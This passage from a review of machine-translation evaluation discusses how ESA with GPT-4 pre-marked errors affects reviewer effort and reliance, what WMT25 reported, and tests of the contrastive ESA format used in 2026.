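The model saved only six seconds per segment. Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but this is mostly because the model supplied so many marks. The comparison again mixes the effects of format and expertise, since bilingual speakers did the work without the model. When professional translators used plain ESA in Kocmi and colleagues' second run, they marked 1.00 errors per segment, so the model's effect on the number of marks may be much smaller than the difference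 in the table.

The researchers conclude that reviewers didn't rely on the model too much. Reviewers changed as many marks at the end of the task as at the start, which is evidence against habituation. They also caught most of the planted errors, which were deliberately left unmarked. They accepted 84% of the model's marks in the document before a planted error and 73% in the document after it, so an obvious failure made them more careful.

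However, reviewers could make a steady number of changes even if they relied on the model from the beginning. When GPT-4 marked nothing, reviewers added nothing 88% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the model finds nearly all the errors, but reviewers could also have looked less closely at unmarked text. A plausible mistranslation might be harder to spot than random words. The higher agreement may also just reflect the shared starting point, as with the doctors who edited the same drafts.

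The clearest risk is that a model will favour its own translations. GPT-4 was one of the translation systems under review, and it ranked first both by its own error marks and in the ratings of reviewers who started from those marks. Zouhar and colleagues suggest having two different language models mark the errors to reduce this bias.

### What WMT uses now

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. Reviewers marked the errors themselves. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

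Even with the same format, agreement between reviewers varied widely by language. The correlation between their scores for the same texts was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.17 for Maasai. Neither the time reviewers took nor the number of errors they marked predicted how closely they agreed.

The organisers also noticed that literary texts got the highest scores. One explanation is that they hadn't picked out especially difficult stories, as they had for news and speech. Another is that reviewers who mark errors have nothing to highlight in a translation without mistakes, so it scores high even if it is dull or loses the author's voice.

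For 2026, WMT (2026) adopted contrastive ESA, which shows several translations of the same document side by side. Reviewers still mark errors and score each translation, but they read the original only once. They choose scores in steps of five, with a description of each range. For example, a score of 45 to 60 means that the translation needs substantial revision before anyone can use it.

The developers of this format tested it on ten English-to-Japanese translations of 97 segments, with professional translators as reviewers. The results are in Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*:

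| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Average gap between two reviewers' scores | Errors marked per segment | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points | 1.9 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points | 1.3 | Tied 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points | 1.5 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points | 1.6 | 3rd |

Reviewers worked fastest and agreed most closely when they saw three translations at a time. The researchers expected that an error in one translation would help reviewers find errors in the others, but reviewers marked fewer errors when they saw more translations. The experiment had no planted errors, so it is unclear whether reviewers were more selective or missed more errors.

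The human translation's rise from fifth to third could be chance, since only one point separated third place from fifth when reviewers saw one translation at a time. The two leading systems remained the top two in all four versions. A translation tended to score slightly lower when shown with a stronger one, so WMT needs to vary which systems appear together.

Reviewers in the 2026 competition produced 561,481 error marks on 102,060 items, according to *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the published data. About half the marks are major and half minor, and none has a category. A team can use the data to see how its system ranks and which passages reviewers disliked, but it would have to classify the marks itself to learn whether the system mostly mistranslates or leaves things out.
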